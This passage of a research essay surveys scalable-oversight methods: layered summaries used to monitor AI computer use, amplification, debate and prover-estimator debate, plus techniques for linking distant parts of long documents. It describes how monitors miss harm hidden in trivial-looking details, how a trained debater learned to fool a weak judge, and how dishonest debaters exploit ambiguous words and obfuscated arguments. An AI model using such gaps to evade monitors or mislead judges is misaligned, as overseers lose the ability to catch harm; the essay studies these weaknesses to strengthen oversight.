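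A similar design would work for summaries, which this test did not cover. A researcher could write documents in which known facts depend on each other across chunk boundaries, then record whether each fact disappears from a chunk's summary, disappears in a merge, or survives but is attached to the wrong thing. More than half of the errors in the agent's run were consequences of other errors, which shows why a raw count of errors in a final summary can mislead. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (2026) describes a similar effect in search systems that rely on summaries, where omissions and distortions pass unnoticed into the final answer.

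### Summaries of what AI systems are doing

An overseer of AI activity faces a harder version of the problem, because there may be no reader who knows the whole text. When Anthropic let Claude operate computers in October 2024, it needed to detect misuse across far more activity than people could read. Sumers and colleagues describe a system of layered summaries with three steps:

1. A model condenses each interaction, which can contain hundreds of thousands of tokens of text and images, to a few hundred tokens. The summary has a fixed structure that covers what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and facts such as the languages used.
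2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user, and reports on the overall pattern. It describes the types of activity, considers possible harms, and cites typical interactions.
3. The report includes a rating for harm, which helps to decide what people should review. The reviewers can follow the citations back to the original interactions.

The instructions describe known types of harm, but the model must also flag anything else that is clearly harmful. This is how the system caught attempts to buy ingredients for explosives, which its list didn't cover. Apart from known testers' activity, the worst behaviour it found was a small amount of advertising spam on online marketplaces.

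Staff compared a varied sample of the first-level summaries, written by a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough, and 98% complete enough, to judge whether there was harm. These results are much better than those for the book summaries, but the standard was different, since a summary could pass with minor faults.

Sumers and colleagues give no such figures for the second level, which they say is harder to measure because its reports draw broader conclusions. A reviewer first read the report and, if it seemed to show a violation, then read the cited interactions and a random sample of others. The team found the reports highly reliable. But this procedure reveals false alarms better than missed harm, because the reviewer had no reason to read further when a report seemed to show no violation.

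Harm that appears only across several interactions is hard for any monitoring system to detect. A conventional classifier would give each click in the advertising example a score near zero, and adding up hundreds of these scores wouldn't distinguish testing from fraud. Summaries are more useful because they keep some of the content, so a model can compare interactions. Anthropic's tool Clio also groups summaries from many users to find broad patterns.

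The 98% figure for completeness provides little evidence about this case because the staff who gave the ratings looked at one interaction at a time. They could judge only whether each summary contained everything that mattered in that interaction. Like the summarizer of the 1,000 payments, they couldn't know which detail would matter later.

Scattered omissions would do little to hide a pattern that runs through hundreds of interactions. If 2% of 300 summaries lacked an important detail, the model at the second level would still have 294 that contained it. The danger is greater when a detail seems trivial in each interaction, because every summary may omit it. If all 300 left out which button the user clicked, each could still pass as complete, and the second-level report would describe 300 ordinary visits to a website.

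## Whether recursive evaluation and debate survive links between branches

A layered summary passes upward only what its writers thought worth keeping. Iterated amplification and debate are more flexible because someone can choose what to examine after learning the question. But in both, people or models judge one part of a question without seeing the rest, so both can fail when two parts depend on each other. Unlike amplification, debate has an opponent who can see the whole argument and gains by exposing its mistakes, but this helps only if the opponent can find the mistake and explain it to the judge in the space allowed.

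### How the methods divide a question

Factored cognition means breaking mental work into pieces small enough that someone who sees only one piece can do it well. Amplification and debate both rest on a strong version of this idea. Barnes and Christiano, in *Debate update* (2020), state it as the hypothesis that much of what a capable model knows has a supporting argument that may be enormous, but in which a person can understand every step.

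In iterated amplification, a person builds such an argument from the top down by splitting up a question and combining the answers from copies of a model. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) uses Amp(*M*) to mean a person answering a question with access to a model *M*. Training teaches *M* to imitate Amp(*M*), and the process repeats with the improved model.

If the person always asks three subquestions, then after one round the model imitates a person with three helpers. After ten rounds, it imitates a tree with 3¹⁰ = 59,049 questions at the bottom, though nobody wrote that tree out. Christiano and colleagues tried the method on algorithmic problems, where it learned complex behaviour without outside reward.

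Each copy of the model is given only its own subquestion, so the person has to include everything the copy needs before knowing what the other copies will answer. For example, a copy that hasn't been given the list of aims can't answer "How did the second aim turn out?"

In recursive debate, one AI system makes a claim and splits it into subclaims, an opponent picks one to challenge, and the two repeat the process on that subclaim until the disagreement is small enough for a person to settle. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a large change to a program. The opponent says that one function returns a wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the opponent disputes one step, a call to a library. The author cites the library's documentation, and the opponent replies that the live system runs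 a different version, so the judge only has to check the version number.

*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains why debate follows a single path like this. A version of the computation that a person could check may be far too long to write down, even if the AI system's own version is short. With two subclaims per claim and 20 levels, there are 1,048,576 statements at the bottom, and the judge looks at one. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) showed that a judge with modest computing power could in theory settle any problem in the class PSPACE this way. These problems need only a moderate amount of memory but may take an astronomical amount of time. The proof assumes that both debaters play perfectly, so the opponent always knows which subclaim is false.

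### An argument that some verdicts will be wrong

The earlier findings on texts and arguments suggest a general case against all these methods:

1. Real material contains links between branches.
2. Only limited messages pass between branches.
3. Some of the links decide the verdict.
4. The judge of one branch can't tell which links those are.

Therefore, some verdicts will be wrong even though every local judgement is right given what each judge could see. The schools passage is a small example, in which two accurate summaries merged into a false one. An overseer needs to know how often this happens.

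One objection to the claim about real material is that the person who splits a question chooses the parts. The annotated texts came in an order their authors had fixed, whereas an overseer can sort by topic and put two clauses that refer to each other into the same subquestion. Sorting removes many crossings, but it can't help when a statement supports conclusions in several branches, as at least 15% of the supporting statements did in the comments on debt collection. The claim about real material is the premise with the most evidence, although the counts describe what people wrote and not the subquestions an overseer would generate.

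The limit on messages is partly a design choice. An overseer can allow longer reports or let one reader question another. If every reviewer could read everything, any of them could follow any link, but there would be no reason to split the work. The limit returns once the material is too large for one reader, and the INDEX bound shows how long a message has to be if its sender doesn't know which detail will matter. Readers can get around that bound by asking questions, but only if somebody knows which questions to ask.

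Most links between branches probably don't decide the verdict, because conclusions often rest on more evidence than they need. In an example from Brown-Cohen and colleagues, two-thirds of studies find a drug effective. Even if nearly a sixth of all the studies turned out to be worthless, most would still favour the drug. A link that discredits one study wouldn't change the verdict, but a link that discredits a method they all used would. The premise that links decide verdicts has the least evidence. Examples show that losing a link can reverse a verdict, but neither the annotated corpora nor the tests of book summaries measure how often this happens. The corpora record links without verdicts, and the tests record errors without tracing them to links.

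Debate was designed so that a branch judge doesn't have to spot the important link, because the opponent has seen the whole argument and wins by pointing it out. Even without an opponent, a reader who sees "the second met with none" can notice that something is missing. But the record of payment 617 looked like the other 999, so its reader had no warning. An opponent also has to explain the link in very few words, which proved difficult in the closest experiment with people.

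### Judging film reviews one step at a time

The research organisation Ought (2020) tested whether people who each see one step of an argument can jointly tell true claims from false ones. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that they were at least 90% sure was true or at least 90% sure was false. The expert then argued for the claim, whether or not it was true, using subclaims and short quotations. A second expert, who had also read the review, added quotations to rebut each step.

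The judges hadn't read the review. Some judges saw a subclaim with its quotations and estimated how likely it was to be true. Others saw the main claim and estimated how likely it was to be true if all the subclaims were true. At least four people judged each step, and one weak step was enough to reject the whole claim. There were 51 reviews and 2,722 judgements.

| What the judges saw | True claims accepted | False claims accepted | Accuracy |
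|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 2 of 25 | 0 of 26 | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 9 of 25 | 2 of 26 | 65% |
| Separate steps, with subclaims | 10 of 24 | 1 of 25 | 69% |

(The last row leaves out two reviews that had too few judgements.)

Rejecting every claim would have scored 51%, so the method worked a little. It was good at rejecting false claims but also rejected most true ones. The figures overstate its accuracy because Ought picked the passing mark for each row after seeing the data. In the last row, a claim passed only if hardly any of its roughly 30 judgements fell below 23%. With two other reasonable rules, accuracy on the same judgements was 59% and 55%. Splitting the argument into steps gave no clear advantage over showing one judge the quotations.

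Ought then looked at nine false claims that had passed under the 59% rule. One said that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the activists "rich kids" and "slumming brats", so a judge who saw only those words could reasonably accept the claim. Remarks scattered through the review, such as one that a member of the group was a college graduate, made it clear that the reviewer meant immature adults. But a rebuttal could quote only 200 characters, and the review might run to 5,000. Ought estimates that such a claim is over 60% likely to be true given the quotation and under 10% likely given the whole text.

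This is a small version of the four-premise argument, and the rebutter had read everything. Ought lists ambiguous or figurative evidence as a cause in three of the nine cases. Three out of 25 false claims is the closest thing to a rate for links that decide a verdict. The rate is very rough, because Ought wasn't counting links and the number of cases could easily have been one or six.

Most of the nine cases had a different problem, which the judges had enough information to notice. One claim said that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims said that the film was political and that the reviewer was excited to see the film spread. Neither said that the reviewer was excited because of the politics, and the excitement was actually about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges overlooked the gap, and the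 rebutter couldn't point it out because rebuttals had to be quotations. In eight of the nine cases, judges failed to notice that evidence was missing.

Of the 12 true claims that failed, six had evidence too indirect or ambiguous for a small tree. One review has a paragraph about a decent woman's run of bad luck at work, in traffic and in a bar. The paragraph as a whole suggests that the film is good, but no sentence in it says so.

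The experiment was small, and the same Ought employees wrote the claims and the trees. They had instructions to choose claims that suited two levels of argument, so claims that fit a tree badly were probably rarer than in ordinary material. Ought hoped to move on to whole collections of books.

### Debates in which the judge reads everything

Most later experiments have tested the effect of having an opponent, not the effect of the splitting. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) summarizes their mixed results. In 2022, short debates between people about a long story did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 study found that debate helped when the debaters were skilled people but not when they were GPT-4. Results with AI judges in 2024 were better when the debaters could see a text that the judge couldn't.

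Kenton and colleagues used debate to train a model, which earlier studies had rarely done. Their model, from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash family, solved competition mathematics problems in one role, "Alice", and criticised the solutions in another, "Bob". A weaker model, the judge, read both and decided whether Alice's answer was right. Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge, whose approval kept rising while the share of correct answers peaked and then fell. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without him, and stayed near that peak. Training on the true answers reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and training without Bob.

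Brown-Cohen and Kenton report in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* that Bob, the critic, won almost every debate in early runs without a word limit, whether or not Alice was right. Even with a limit, he wrote in capitals and demanded that the judge reject Alice's "catastrophic" errors. The final experiments limited each critique to 150 words. The authors acknowledge that this may stop a critic from explaining a subtle point. A link between distant parts of an argument is the sort of point that takes room to explain.

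The judge also has to be capable enough to use the arguments. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *When does debate help a weak judge?*, compared debate with consultancy, in which a single AI adviser argues for an answer. On code, logic and mathematics, debate did better only when the judge was above a certain level of ability. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that humans corrected their judgments and weaker models did not in three-round debates where neither side could concede. If that holds generally, experiments with weak AI judges understate how much debate could help people.

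These results give some support to the objection that an opponent can point out a missing link to the judge, but they don't test it directly. Kenton and colleagues' judge read the entire exchange, so it never judged one branch without having seen another.

### Words that change meaning between branches

At Ought, people judging a main claim had to assume that all its subclaims were true. This assumption is safe only if the subclaims can all be true together and their words keep the same meaning throughout. A dishonest debater can exploit this assumption, and Barnes and Christiano's team at OpenAI found that this happened in debates between people.

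In the team's example, a debater claims that there are five prime numbers between 0 and 10, when there are four (2, 3, 5 and 7). The debater offers two subclaims, that there are three primes between 0 and 5 and two between 5 and 10. If the opponent challenges either subclaim, the debater lists the primes, which are 2, 3 and 5 for the first and 5 and 7 for the second. Both subclaims are true if "between" includes both ends. But if the opponent challenges the addition, the debater can say that "between 5 and 10" leaves out 5, so nothing is counted twice.

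No single reading of "between" makes all three steps correct. But the debate follows only one path, so the debater can wait to see which step is questioned and then choose a reading that makes that step correct. Several branches share the definition, as they might share a premise, and the judge of any one branch has no reason to think it means something else in the others.

The opponent could ask for a definition of "between" at the start. The team's physics debates were harder, because almost any phrase could have a second meaning. In a puzzle about floating ice with an air bubble inside, "the iceberg" might or might not include the air, and the answer could depend on which was meant. Nobody can define every such phrase in advance within the few hundred characters that a judge will read.

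Barnes and Christiano's solution is cross-examination. Whenever an AI debater makes a statement, the system saves a copy of the debater as it was at that moment. Later, the opponent can ask the copy what the statement meant. The copy doesn't know which branch the debate has entered, so it can't pick the convenient meaning. In the example, the opponent asks whether "between 5 and 10" includes 5:

- If the copy says yes, the opponent challenges the addition, which counts 5 twice.
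- If the copy says no, the opponent challenges the second subclaim, since only 7 is left.
- If the answer changes when the opponent asks again, the opponent shows the judge the contradiction.

Cross-examination forces a debater to commit to one version of the whole argument before knowing which part the opponent will attack. In theory, this extends the problems debate can decide from PSPACE to NEXP, a class where the proof of an answer can be exponentially long. People can't be copied, so in the human experiments a teammate who had seen the debate only up to the disputed statement could answer instead.

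The method still relies on an opponent to suspect a particular word, and amplification has no opponent. If two copies of a model interpret "the iceberg" differently, the person combining their answers will notice only if the answers happen to show the difference.

Barnes and Christiano describe a related problem with probabilities. An honest debater may know that claims A and B can't both be true, but not which one is false. Giving each a probability of 50% suggests a 25% chance that both are true, when the correct figure is zero. Their remedy is to have debaters answer the questions in order, taking earlier answers as given. For example, A is 50% likely, and B is 0% likely if A is true. Double counting a shared premise is the same kind of mistake, and correcting either one requires somebody to know that the claims are connected.

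### Flaws that nobody can find

Even with cross-examination, the team couldn't stop a dishonest debater from building an argument so large that both sides know it contains a mistake but neither knows where. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument. The mistake may be in a single step, but there are so many steps that no single one looks likely to be wrong.

Barnes and Christiano give the example of a number that is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows both debaters that it isn't prime, but finding its factors would take far too long. The dishonest debater says that it is prime, divides the smaller numbers into ranges, and claims that each one contains no factor. At least one of these claims is false, but the opponent can only guess which, so the debate will almost certainly examine a true one. Barnes and Christiano doubt that this example would fool a judge, who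 could learn that factors are hard to find, but they use it because its structure is easy to see.

A second construction works for any false claim F:

1. Pick some statement A that is as likely to be true as false.
2. Argue that A is true, and that if A is true then F is true.

If A is false, the first step is false and the second is true, because logic counts an "if" statement as true when its condition is false. If A is true, the first step is true and the second is false. Exactly one step is therefore false, and nobody knows which. The debater can split each step again in a similar way, using slightly longer formulas, so that only one of four statements is false, then one of eight. After 20 rounds, an opponent who chooses at random has about one chance in a million of reaching the false statement.

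The obvious defence, distrusting long arguments in which every step has to hold, can also lead a judge to distrust honest arguments. Barnes and Christiano drafted honest answers to some of their physics questions, and two had reached about 30 steps with less than half of the argument written. If an argument depends on 30 steps, each 99% certain, and the doubts are independent, its conclusion is only 74% certain. To trust the conclusion, a judge would have to be surer of each step than people usually can be.

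They concluded that debate can be trusted only with arguments small enough that checking steps at random would find a mistake, or robust enough that one mistake doesn't matter. They expected amplification to face the same limit, since a person can split a question into subquestions that the model can't answer, and the tree may look just like a good one. Five years later, *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (2025) still named obfuscated arguments as the main way a debate's result could differ from that of a full examination of the argument. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), from Google DeepMind, listed them as an open research problem.

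Obfuscation is easy to confuse with a link between branches, because in both cases every step the judge checks looks fine. They differ in whether checking every step would reveal the problem. The ranges of numbers form a perfect tree, and a judge with unlimited time would eventually reach the range that contains a factor and see that the claim about it is false. In the schools passage, every half and every merge is accurate by itself, so a judge could check them all without finding a mistake. The problem only becomes visible when somebody reads two particular parts together.

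### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen and colleagues' answer to obfuscation is to stop asking the opponent to find the mistake. In prover-estimator debate, the opponent only has to say how likely each subclaim is to be true. They call the prover Alice and the estimator Bob:

1. Alice answers the question, and Bob gives a probability.
2. Alice splits the claim into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including for each combination of true and false.
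4. Alice picks the subclaim where Bob seems most wrong, and says whether his estimate is too high or too low.
5. They repeat this with the chosen subclaim until a person can check the statement directly.

In each round, Alice earns a reward if Bob's new estimates disagree with his previous estimate in the direction she predicted. The rewards grow from round to round, and the last reward depends on the person's judgement.

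Suppose Alice hides one false subclaim among ten, and neither she nor Bob knows which one it is. Bob gives each a 10% chance of being false. Alice has to pick one, and it is probably true, in which case Bob's estimate was off by only 0.1. If she does the same again at the next level, he is off by at most 0.01. Alice therefore can't benefit from a mistake she can't locate, whereas she would have won under the older rules.

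Under the guarantee, an honest Alice who can answer all her own subclaims, and whose argument is stable, can expect a positive payoff against any Bob. If Alice is dishonest, there is always a Bob, with only moderately more computing power than she has, who holds her expected payoff down to a level that depends on how often she is right. Training should therefore push Alice towards correct answers. The guarantee holds on average over many questions, so the judge can still be wrong about a particular one.

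An argument is stable if small errors about its subclaims cause only small errors about the claim. More exactly, if each subclaim is wrong with probability at most ε, the verdict on the claim changes with probability at most ρ × ε, where ρ is a fixed number. In the drug example, ρ is 4, so if each study has a 5% chance of being overturned, the majority has at most a 20% chance of changing. An argument that needs all ten of its premises has a ρ of 10, because a 10% chance of error in each could add up to certain failure.

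An honest Alice is guaranteed a payoff of 1/ρ^(*d*+1), where *d* is the depth of the argument. At a depth of three, that is 1/256 for the drug and 1/10,000 for the argument with ten necessary premises. Long chains of strict reasoning therefore give a very weak training signal. If Alice can find only an unstable argument, the protocol may reject a true answer, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues regard as the safer mistake. They suggest leaving mathematical proofs to proof-checking software and using debate for conclusions that rest on many uncertain pieces of evidence.

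The protocol was designed to counter obfuscation, but it also handles some links between branches. The bound with ρ holds however the errors are related. If all the drug studies shared a method that had a 5% chance of being worthless, they would all fail together 5% of the time, which is well within the 20%. (A 2026 revision of the paper corrected an error in the original definition of stability, which had used conditional probabilities.) At the bottom of the tree, Alice also has to answer without seeing the rest of the debate, so she must give the same answer whichever branch led there. This prevents the trick with "between" in much the same way as cross-examination does.

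This requires more computation from Bob because he has to consider every combination of subclaims. The bound on his work contains a factor of *q* × 2^(3*q*) for *q* subclaims, and going from three subclaims to six multiplies that factor by 1,024. The tables that reviewers needed for exact reports on shared items grew exponentially for the same reason.

The guarantee doesn't cover a link that the argument leaves out. It assumes that correct answers to the subclaims settle the claim, and in the film review about activists they didn't, because the quotations omitted context that changed their meaning. The guarantee also doesn't cover the unstated assumption shared by ten safety papers. If no statement at the bottom of the tree mentions that assumption, the people checking those statements can't find it false.

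Proving that a good Bob exists also doesn't show that training can produce one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues construct him with a procedure that needs the true answers at every step, and they note that nobody could run it. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) tried ordinary training instead. Alice and Bob were separate copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model, and the questions came from QuALITY, a reading test with passages of several thousand words. Larger models checked the final statements. Guan and Hou trained Bob after each round of debates, rewarding accurate probabilities, and trained Alice every fifth round, rewarding wins.

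Neither Alice nor Bob learned much. Bob's accuracy stayed around 60%, and Alice behaved almost the same as the untrained model. Versions with three and eight billion parameters did no better. In a sample debate, Alice's subclaims had little to do with the claims they were meant to support, and Bob rated nearly everything close to 50%, although he could see the passage.

Guan and Hou attribute this to a structural mismatch between the protocol's incentives and the way such models learn, not just to scale. Their evidence doesn't yet support that, because the models were tiny by 2026 standards, the trees were shallow, and a debater that can't write a relevant subclaim isn't really taking part in the debate. They also didn't test obfuscation, which they leave to a later stage with deep trees and hidden flaws. That test could easily include links between branches by placing the two halves of a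 contradiction in different parts of the tree and recording how often Bob lowers his estimate.

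## Ways to carry information between branches

A debater who notices that a clause on page 3 of a contract depends on a definition on page 90 can point this out to the judge. Other methods try to connect the two pages without a debate. They pass rewritten sentences, earlier summaries, a table, a graph of connections or the original text between the parts of the document.

Suppose a company pays $1 million a year for software, including $50,000 for support. The supplier leaks the company's data and causes $5 million of damage. Three pages of their 90-page contract decide how much the company can claim:

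- Page 3 limits the supplier's liability to twice the "Annual Charges".
- Page 60 removes every limit on liability for leaks of confidential data.
- Page 90 defines the Annual Charges as the yearly charges for support.

Someone who read only page 3 would probably put the limit at $2 million. If they also read page 90, they would put it at $100,000. If they read page 60 as well, they would see that there is no limit and that the company can claim the full $5 million.

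### Rewriting sentences so that they stand alone

Decontextualization means rewriting a sentence so that it makes sense without its surroundings. In *Decontextualization*, Choi, Palomaki and colleagues (2021) also require the new sentence to be true in exactly the same circumstances as the original. In the schools passage, "the second met with none" would become "the attempt to teach logical thinking met with no success". The other summary could then list the two aims in reverse order without changing which aim the sentence refers to.

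Choi and colleagues had annotators edit sentences from Wikipedia, for example by replacing "she" with a name or adding "at the 2018 Cannes Film Festival". Of the sentences in the training data, 31% already stood alone, 60% did so after editing, and 9% depended too heavily on the text around them. In a pilot, news and fiction were much harder than Wikipedia, and the team left out plot summaries for the same reason.

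Human annotators took four minutes per sentence on average, so they would need 400 hours for a document of 6,000 sentences. Software takes far less time. On 100 sentences that needed editing, the best model in 2021 resolved every unclear reference 67.5% of the time, compared with 78.5% for the annotators. Current models would probably do better.

The method preserves references but can remove other links. Annotators delete words such as "therefore" and "for instance" when they make sense only in context. Suppose a report describes an inspection and continues, "Therefore, the bridge is safe." The edited sentence, "The bridge is safe", stands alone, but a reader can't tell that it depends on the inspection.

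Adding context to a claim can keep it from matching evidence that doesn't really support it, but *Molecular Facts* (2024) points out that too much context makes the claim harder to correct. If a checker rejects a sentence containing three facts, someone still has to find out which one is false.

In the contract, an editor who had seen page 90 could replace "Annual Charges" on page 3 with "yearly charges for support". But page 3 makes complete sense without the exception on page 60, so the editor would have no reason to add it.

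### Overlapping chunks and passing summaries forward

Overlapping chunks can preserve links between passages just either side of a boundary, but no practical overlap would connect pages 3 and 90. The benefits measured in search software are small. *Parser, Chunking, and Embedding Interactions in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a study of Indian government regulations, found that overlapping 256-token chunks by 32 tokens raised the share of relevant evidence among the top five results from about 87% to 90%, but meant processing about 14% more chunks. An overlap of 64 tokens did worse than 32. *Chunk Twice, Embed Once* (2025) found that overlap usually made no difference to searches of chemistry texts, or made them slightly worse.

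Summaries passed forward can carry information any distance through a document. In *MemDuet* (2026), a model keeps a running summary whose maximum length doesn't grow with the document. The model also has the question from the start, so it can select what to keep, which avoids much of the INDEX problem. An overseer who wants to know whether anything is wrong with a document has no such specific question to give the model.

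If the question is about the data leak, this method could lead to a correct reading of the contract. The reader of page 60 would know from the memory that page 3 sets a limit, and could record the exception. But a small change in wording can hide the connection to page 90. Suppose the memory contains a seemingly fair paraphrase of the limit on page 3, "twice what the customer pays each year". The reader of page 90 then finds a definition of "Annual Charges" that seems unrelated to the limit. If the memory also no longer contains the exception, the overseer sees a limit of $2 million.

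Some links can't be recovered by reading forward only. *MemReread* (2026) describes test documents in which a fact in the second half requires the model to search all the earlier facts for one particular entry. A short memory may no longer contain that entry, so the model has to reread the text.

### A shared table

Readers are less likely to replace a term with a paraphrase if they have to enter it in a table. *PRISM* (2024) uses fixed fields instead of the free-form memory. After each chunk, the model proposes adding or updating particular entries and leaves the rest unchanged. This saves tokens and should reduce the gradual loss of facts that comes from repeatedly rewriting a whole summary.

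For the contract, an overseer could ask every reader to record defined terms and list any that still lack a definition. After page 3, "Annual Charges" would be an open question. After page 90, the overseer would see this:

| Entry | Page | Content | Still open? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Limit on liability | 3 | Twice the Annual Charges | No, answered on page 90 |
| Annual Charges | 90 | Yearly charges for support ($50,000) | No |

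The table correctly links the two pages and gives a limit of $100,000, but it is misleading because it has no place for the exception on page 60, which defines no term and uses none from the table. A column for exceptions would solve this, but someone has to think of it before the reading starts. *Indexing Long Documents for LLM-Based Analysis* (2026) calls this a general weakness of such tables, since people usually choose the columns before they know the questions. It adds that tables are a poor fit for questions like why a character betrays a partner.

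Contracts are easier to put into tables than novels are because their references follow conventions. *Streamlining Industrial Contract Management with Retrieval-Augmented LLMs* (2025) includes instructions for a model to list every clause that a given clause refers to, directly or by implication. *ACORD* (2025), a collection of clauses for people drafting contracts, stores each section together with the sections it refers to. Both methods start from one clause and follow its references. From page 3, they might reach the definition on page 90, but they would miss page 60, which page 3 doesn't refer to.

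### Graphs instead of trees of summaries

A graph index records links in every direction. *IndexRAG* (2026) describes two well-known designs. GraphRAG extracts the people, things and ideas in a set of documents, connects the related ones, and has a model summarize each closely connected group. HippoRAG starts from the items in a question and ranks passages by how strongly the graph connects them to those items.

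In a graph, a passage can connect to any number of others, so a shared premise or a clause with two definitions causes no difficulty. However, if each item belongs to only one group, group summaries can separate linked items, just as splitting a document into chunks can. *SelfGraphRAG* (2026) notes that GraphRAG can also look up an item's immediate neighbours, which avoids this problem.

*RAG vs. GraphRAG* (2025) compared graph indexes with ordinary search. Graphs did better on questions that combine several facts, while ordinary search was reliable for single details. Graphs also took more computation and storage, and many were incomplete or contained errors. A missing link matters more to an overseer than to someone searching for an answer, because the overseer may conclude from it that the two passages are unrelated. In the contract, a graph could connect pages 3 and 60 through the idea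 of liability only if the software that built the graph recognized that both pages concern it.

The result closest to oversight comes from *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning* (2026). A model specification is a document of rules for how an AI model should behave, and two rules can conflict even if they are far apart. VeriSpec, the paper's system, uses a graph of the rules to choose which ones a model examines together. It spent $11.12 for each inconsistency that people confirmed, while versions that grouped rules by section spent more than $58. Those versions also had a model verify the candidates, so most of the saving probably came from how VeriSpec grouped the rules. However, the comparison is based on very few findings, because none of the alternatives to VeriSpec found more than three confirmed inconsistencies.

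### Going back to the source

Asking for a missing detail takes far less communication than passing on every detail that might matter. Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025), in *Recursive Language Models*, built a system around this kind of access. It works as follows:

1. The system stores the full text outside the model and tells the model only basic facts, such as the text's length and how it begins.
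2. The model writes short programs to search the text or cut out pieces of it.
3. Those programs can send pieces to further copies of the model, with a question about each.
4. The system stores the answers for later programs to use, and the process continues until the model gives a final answer.

The table shows scores out of 100 for GPT-5, an OpenAI model from 2025. "Repeated summaries" means condensing the text whenever it fills the model's context. "One level" means the copies can't create further copies.

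| Task | Length in tokens | Whole text | Repeated summaries | Recursive, one level | Recursive, three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer questions about a program | 23,000–4.2 million | 24.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| Combine facts from a few of 1,000 documents | 6–11 million | 0.0 | 70.5 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| Sort nearly every entry in a list and add up the results | 131,000 | 44.0 | 46.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
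| Find pairs of entries that meet a condition | 32,000 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

(The 1,000 documents were too long for GPT-5 to read whole, as were some of the programs.)

The last task is the most relevant, because each answer depends on two entries that may be anywhere in the list. GPT-5's context could have held the text eight times over, but reading it whole was almost useless. A program can go through all the pairs one by one. The recursive system cost $0.33 per question, about twice the $0.16 for reading the whole text. It still scored 43.9 without extra copies of the model, so much of the gain came from letting the model work on the text with programs. The comparison with repeated summaries is a little unfair, because the much weaker GPT-5-nano wrote the summaries.

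More levels of recursion don't always help. Another model, Qwen3-Coder, scored 48.0 on the sorting task with one level but 26.0 with two, a drop Zhang and colleagues attribute to programming mistakes that spread to the copies. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (Wang, 2026) repeated two of the tests with newer models. Kimi K2 scored 86.6 on the sorting task when it read the whole text, 60.0 with one level of recursion and 55.0 with two. On a simple search, DeepSeek v3.2 went from 100% correct in 3.6 seconds to 70% in 344.5 seconds with two levels. Each figure comes from a single run on 20 questions, but a drop from 86.6 to 60.0 is hard to attribute to chance alone.

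It also helps to know how the parts of a problem depend on each other. Zhang and colleagues tested GPT-5.2 on long problems made of connected subproblems. The model solved 38.7% of them by itself and 50.6% with the recursive system, but its score on the mathematical problems fell from 26.0% to 5.6%. When the instructions included hints about how to divide the problems, the mathematical score rose to 32.0% and the overall score to 65.6%.

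OpenAI has adopted a similar idea for its coding tool, Codex. According to the release page for *GPT-6 Astra*, repeated summaries of a long session can omit details such as why an earlier fix failed. In an experimental mode, the model therefore keeps notes and can search earlier parts of the session for anything the notes leave out.

In the contract, a model that merges the summaries could see "twice the Annual Charges" and search for the phrase, which would lead it to page 90. If it also searched for "liability", it would find page 60. The overseer would then see the right answer, $5 million, with three page numbers to check. If the model searched only for "Annual Charges", the overseer would see $100,000 with two page numbers, and that answer would look just as well supported. The model can search for any term, but nothing on those two pages would direct it to page 60.

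### Reading everything at once

The most serious objection to worrying about split relations is that models may no longer need to split documents. According to the website Agentpedia, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 can take in a million tokens, or roughly 1,700 pages, so the 90-page contract would fit many times over.

Current models can find passages in texts of that length almost perfectly. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.3% on a test that required picking the right one of eight similar passages in a text of 512,000 to a million tokens. OpenAI reports a score of 73.8% for its previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol.

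Following links is harder than finding passages. In GraphWalks, a model has to trace connections in a long list. According to Agentpedia, Mythos 5 scored 97.5 out of 100 on a million tokens when it only had to find the items that link directly to a given one. When it had to follow connections through several steps, it scored 79.4 on a million tokens and 91.1 on 256,000.

Those tests use artificial material and specify what the model should look for. *On Finding Inconsistencies in Documents* (Lovering, Ebner and colleagues, 2025) uses a task closer to an overseer's. Financial experts inserted one inconsistency into each of 375 real documents, and models had to find it without hints. The table also includes later results from Kensho's *Can LLMs be trusted to automatically detect inconsistencies within documents?* (2026).

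| Documents | Average tokens | Found by GPT-5 | Found by GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports on employment statistics | 10,000 | 87% | 92% |
| Reports on planned bond sales | 12,000 | 67% | 83% |
| Companies' quarterly reports | 63,000 | 73% | 84% |
| Non-fiction books | 109,000 | 52% | 63% |
| Towns' and cities' bond disclosures | 123,000 | 43% | 60% |
| All | 63,000 | 64% | 76% |

GPT-5.5 still missed about a quarter of the inconsistencies, and more than a third of those in the longest documents. Newer models such as GPT-6 Astra would probably miss fewer. The figures include more than missed links between distant passages, since some of the errors were wrong totals within a single table. But models did worst on structural errors, such as a reference to the wrong table, which involve a link between two places.

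Whole-text reading also did badly in the study of model specifications, where two methods that gave a model the entire document reported 9 and 16 inconsistencies, and people confirmed none of them. So the objection is largely right about finding a known kind of passage, but much weaker about discovering which passages affect each other.

### Can a person check the answer?

The overseer can't read everything, even if a model does. This matters little when the model reports a conflict, because the overseer can read the passages it quotes. GPT-5's reports on the financial documents quoted about 64 tokens on average, while a typical document had 35,000.

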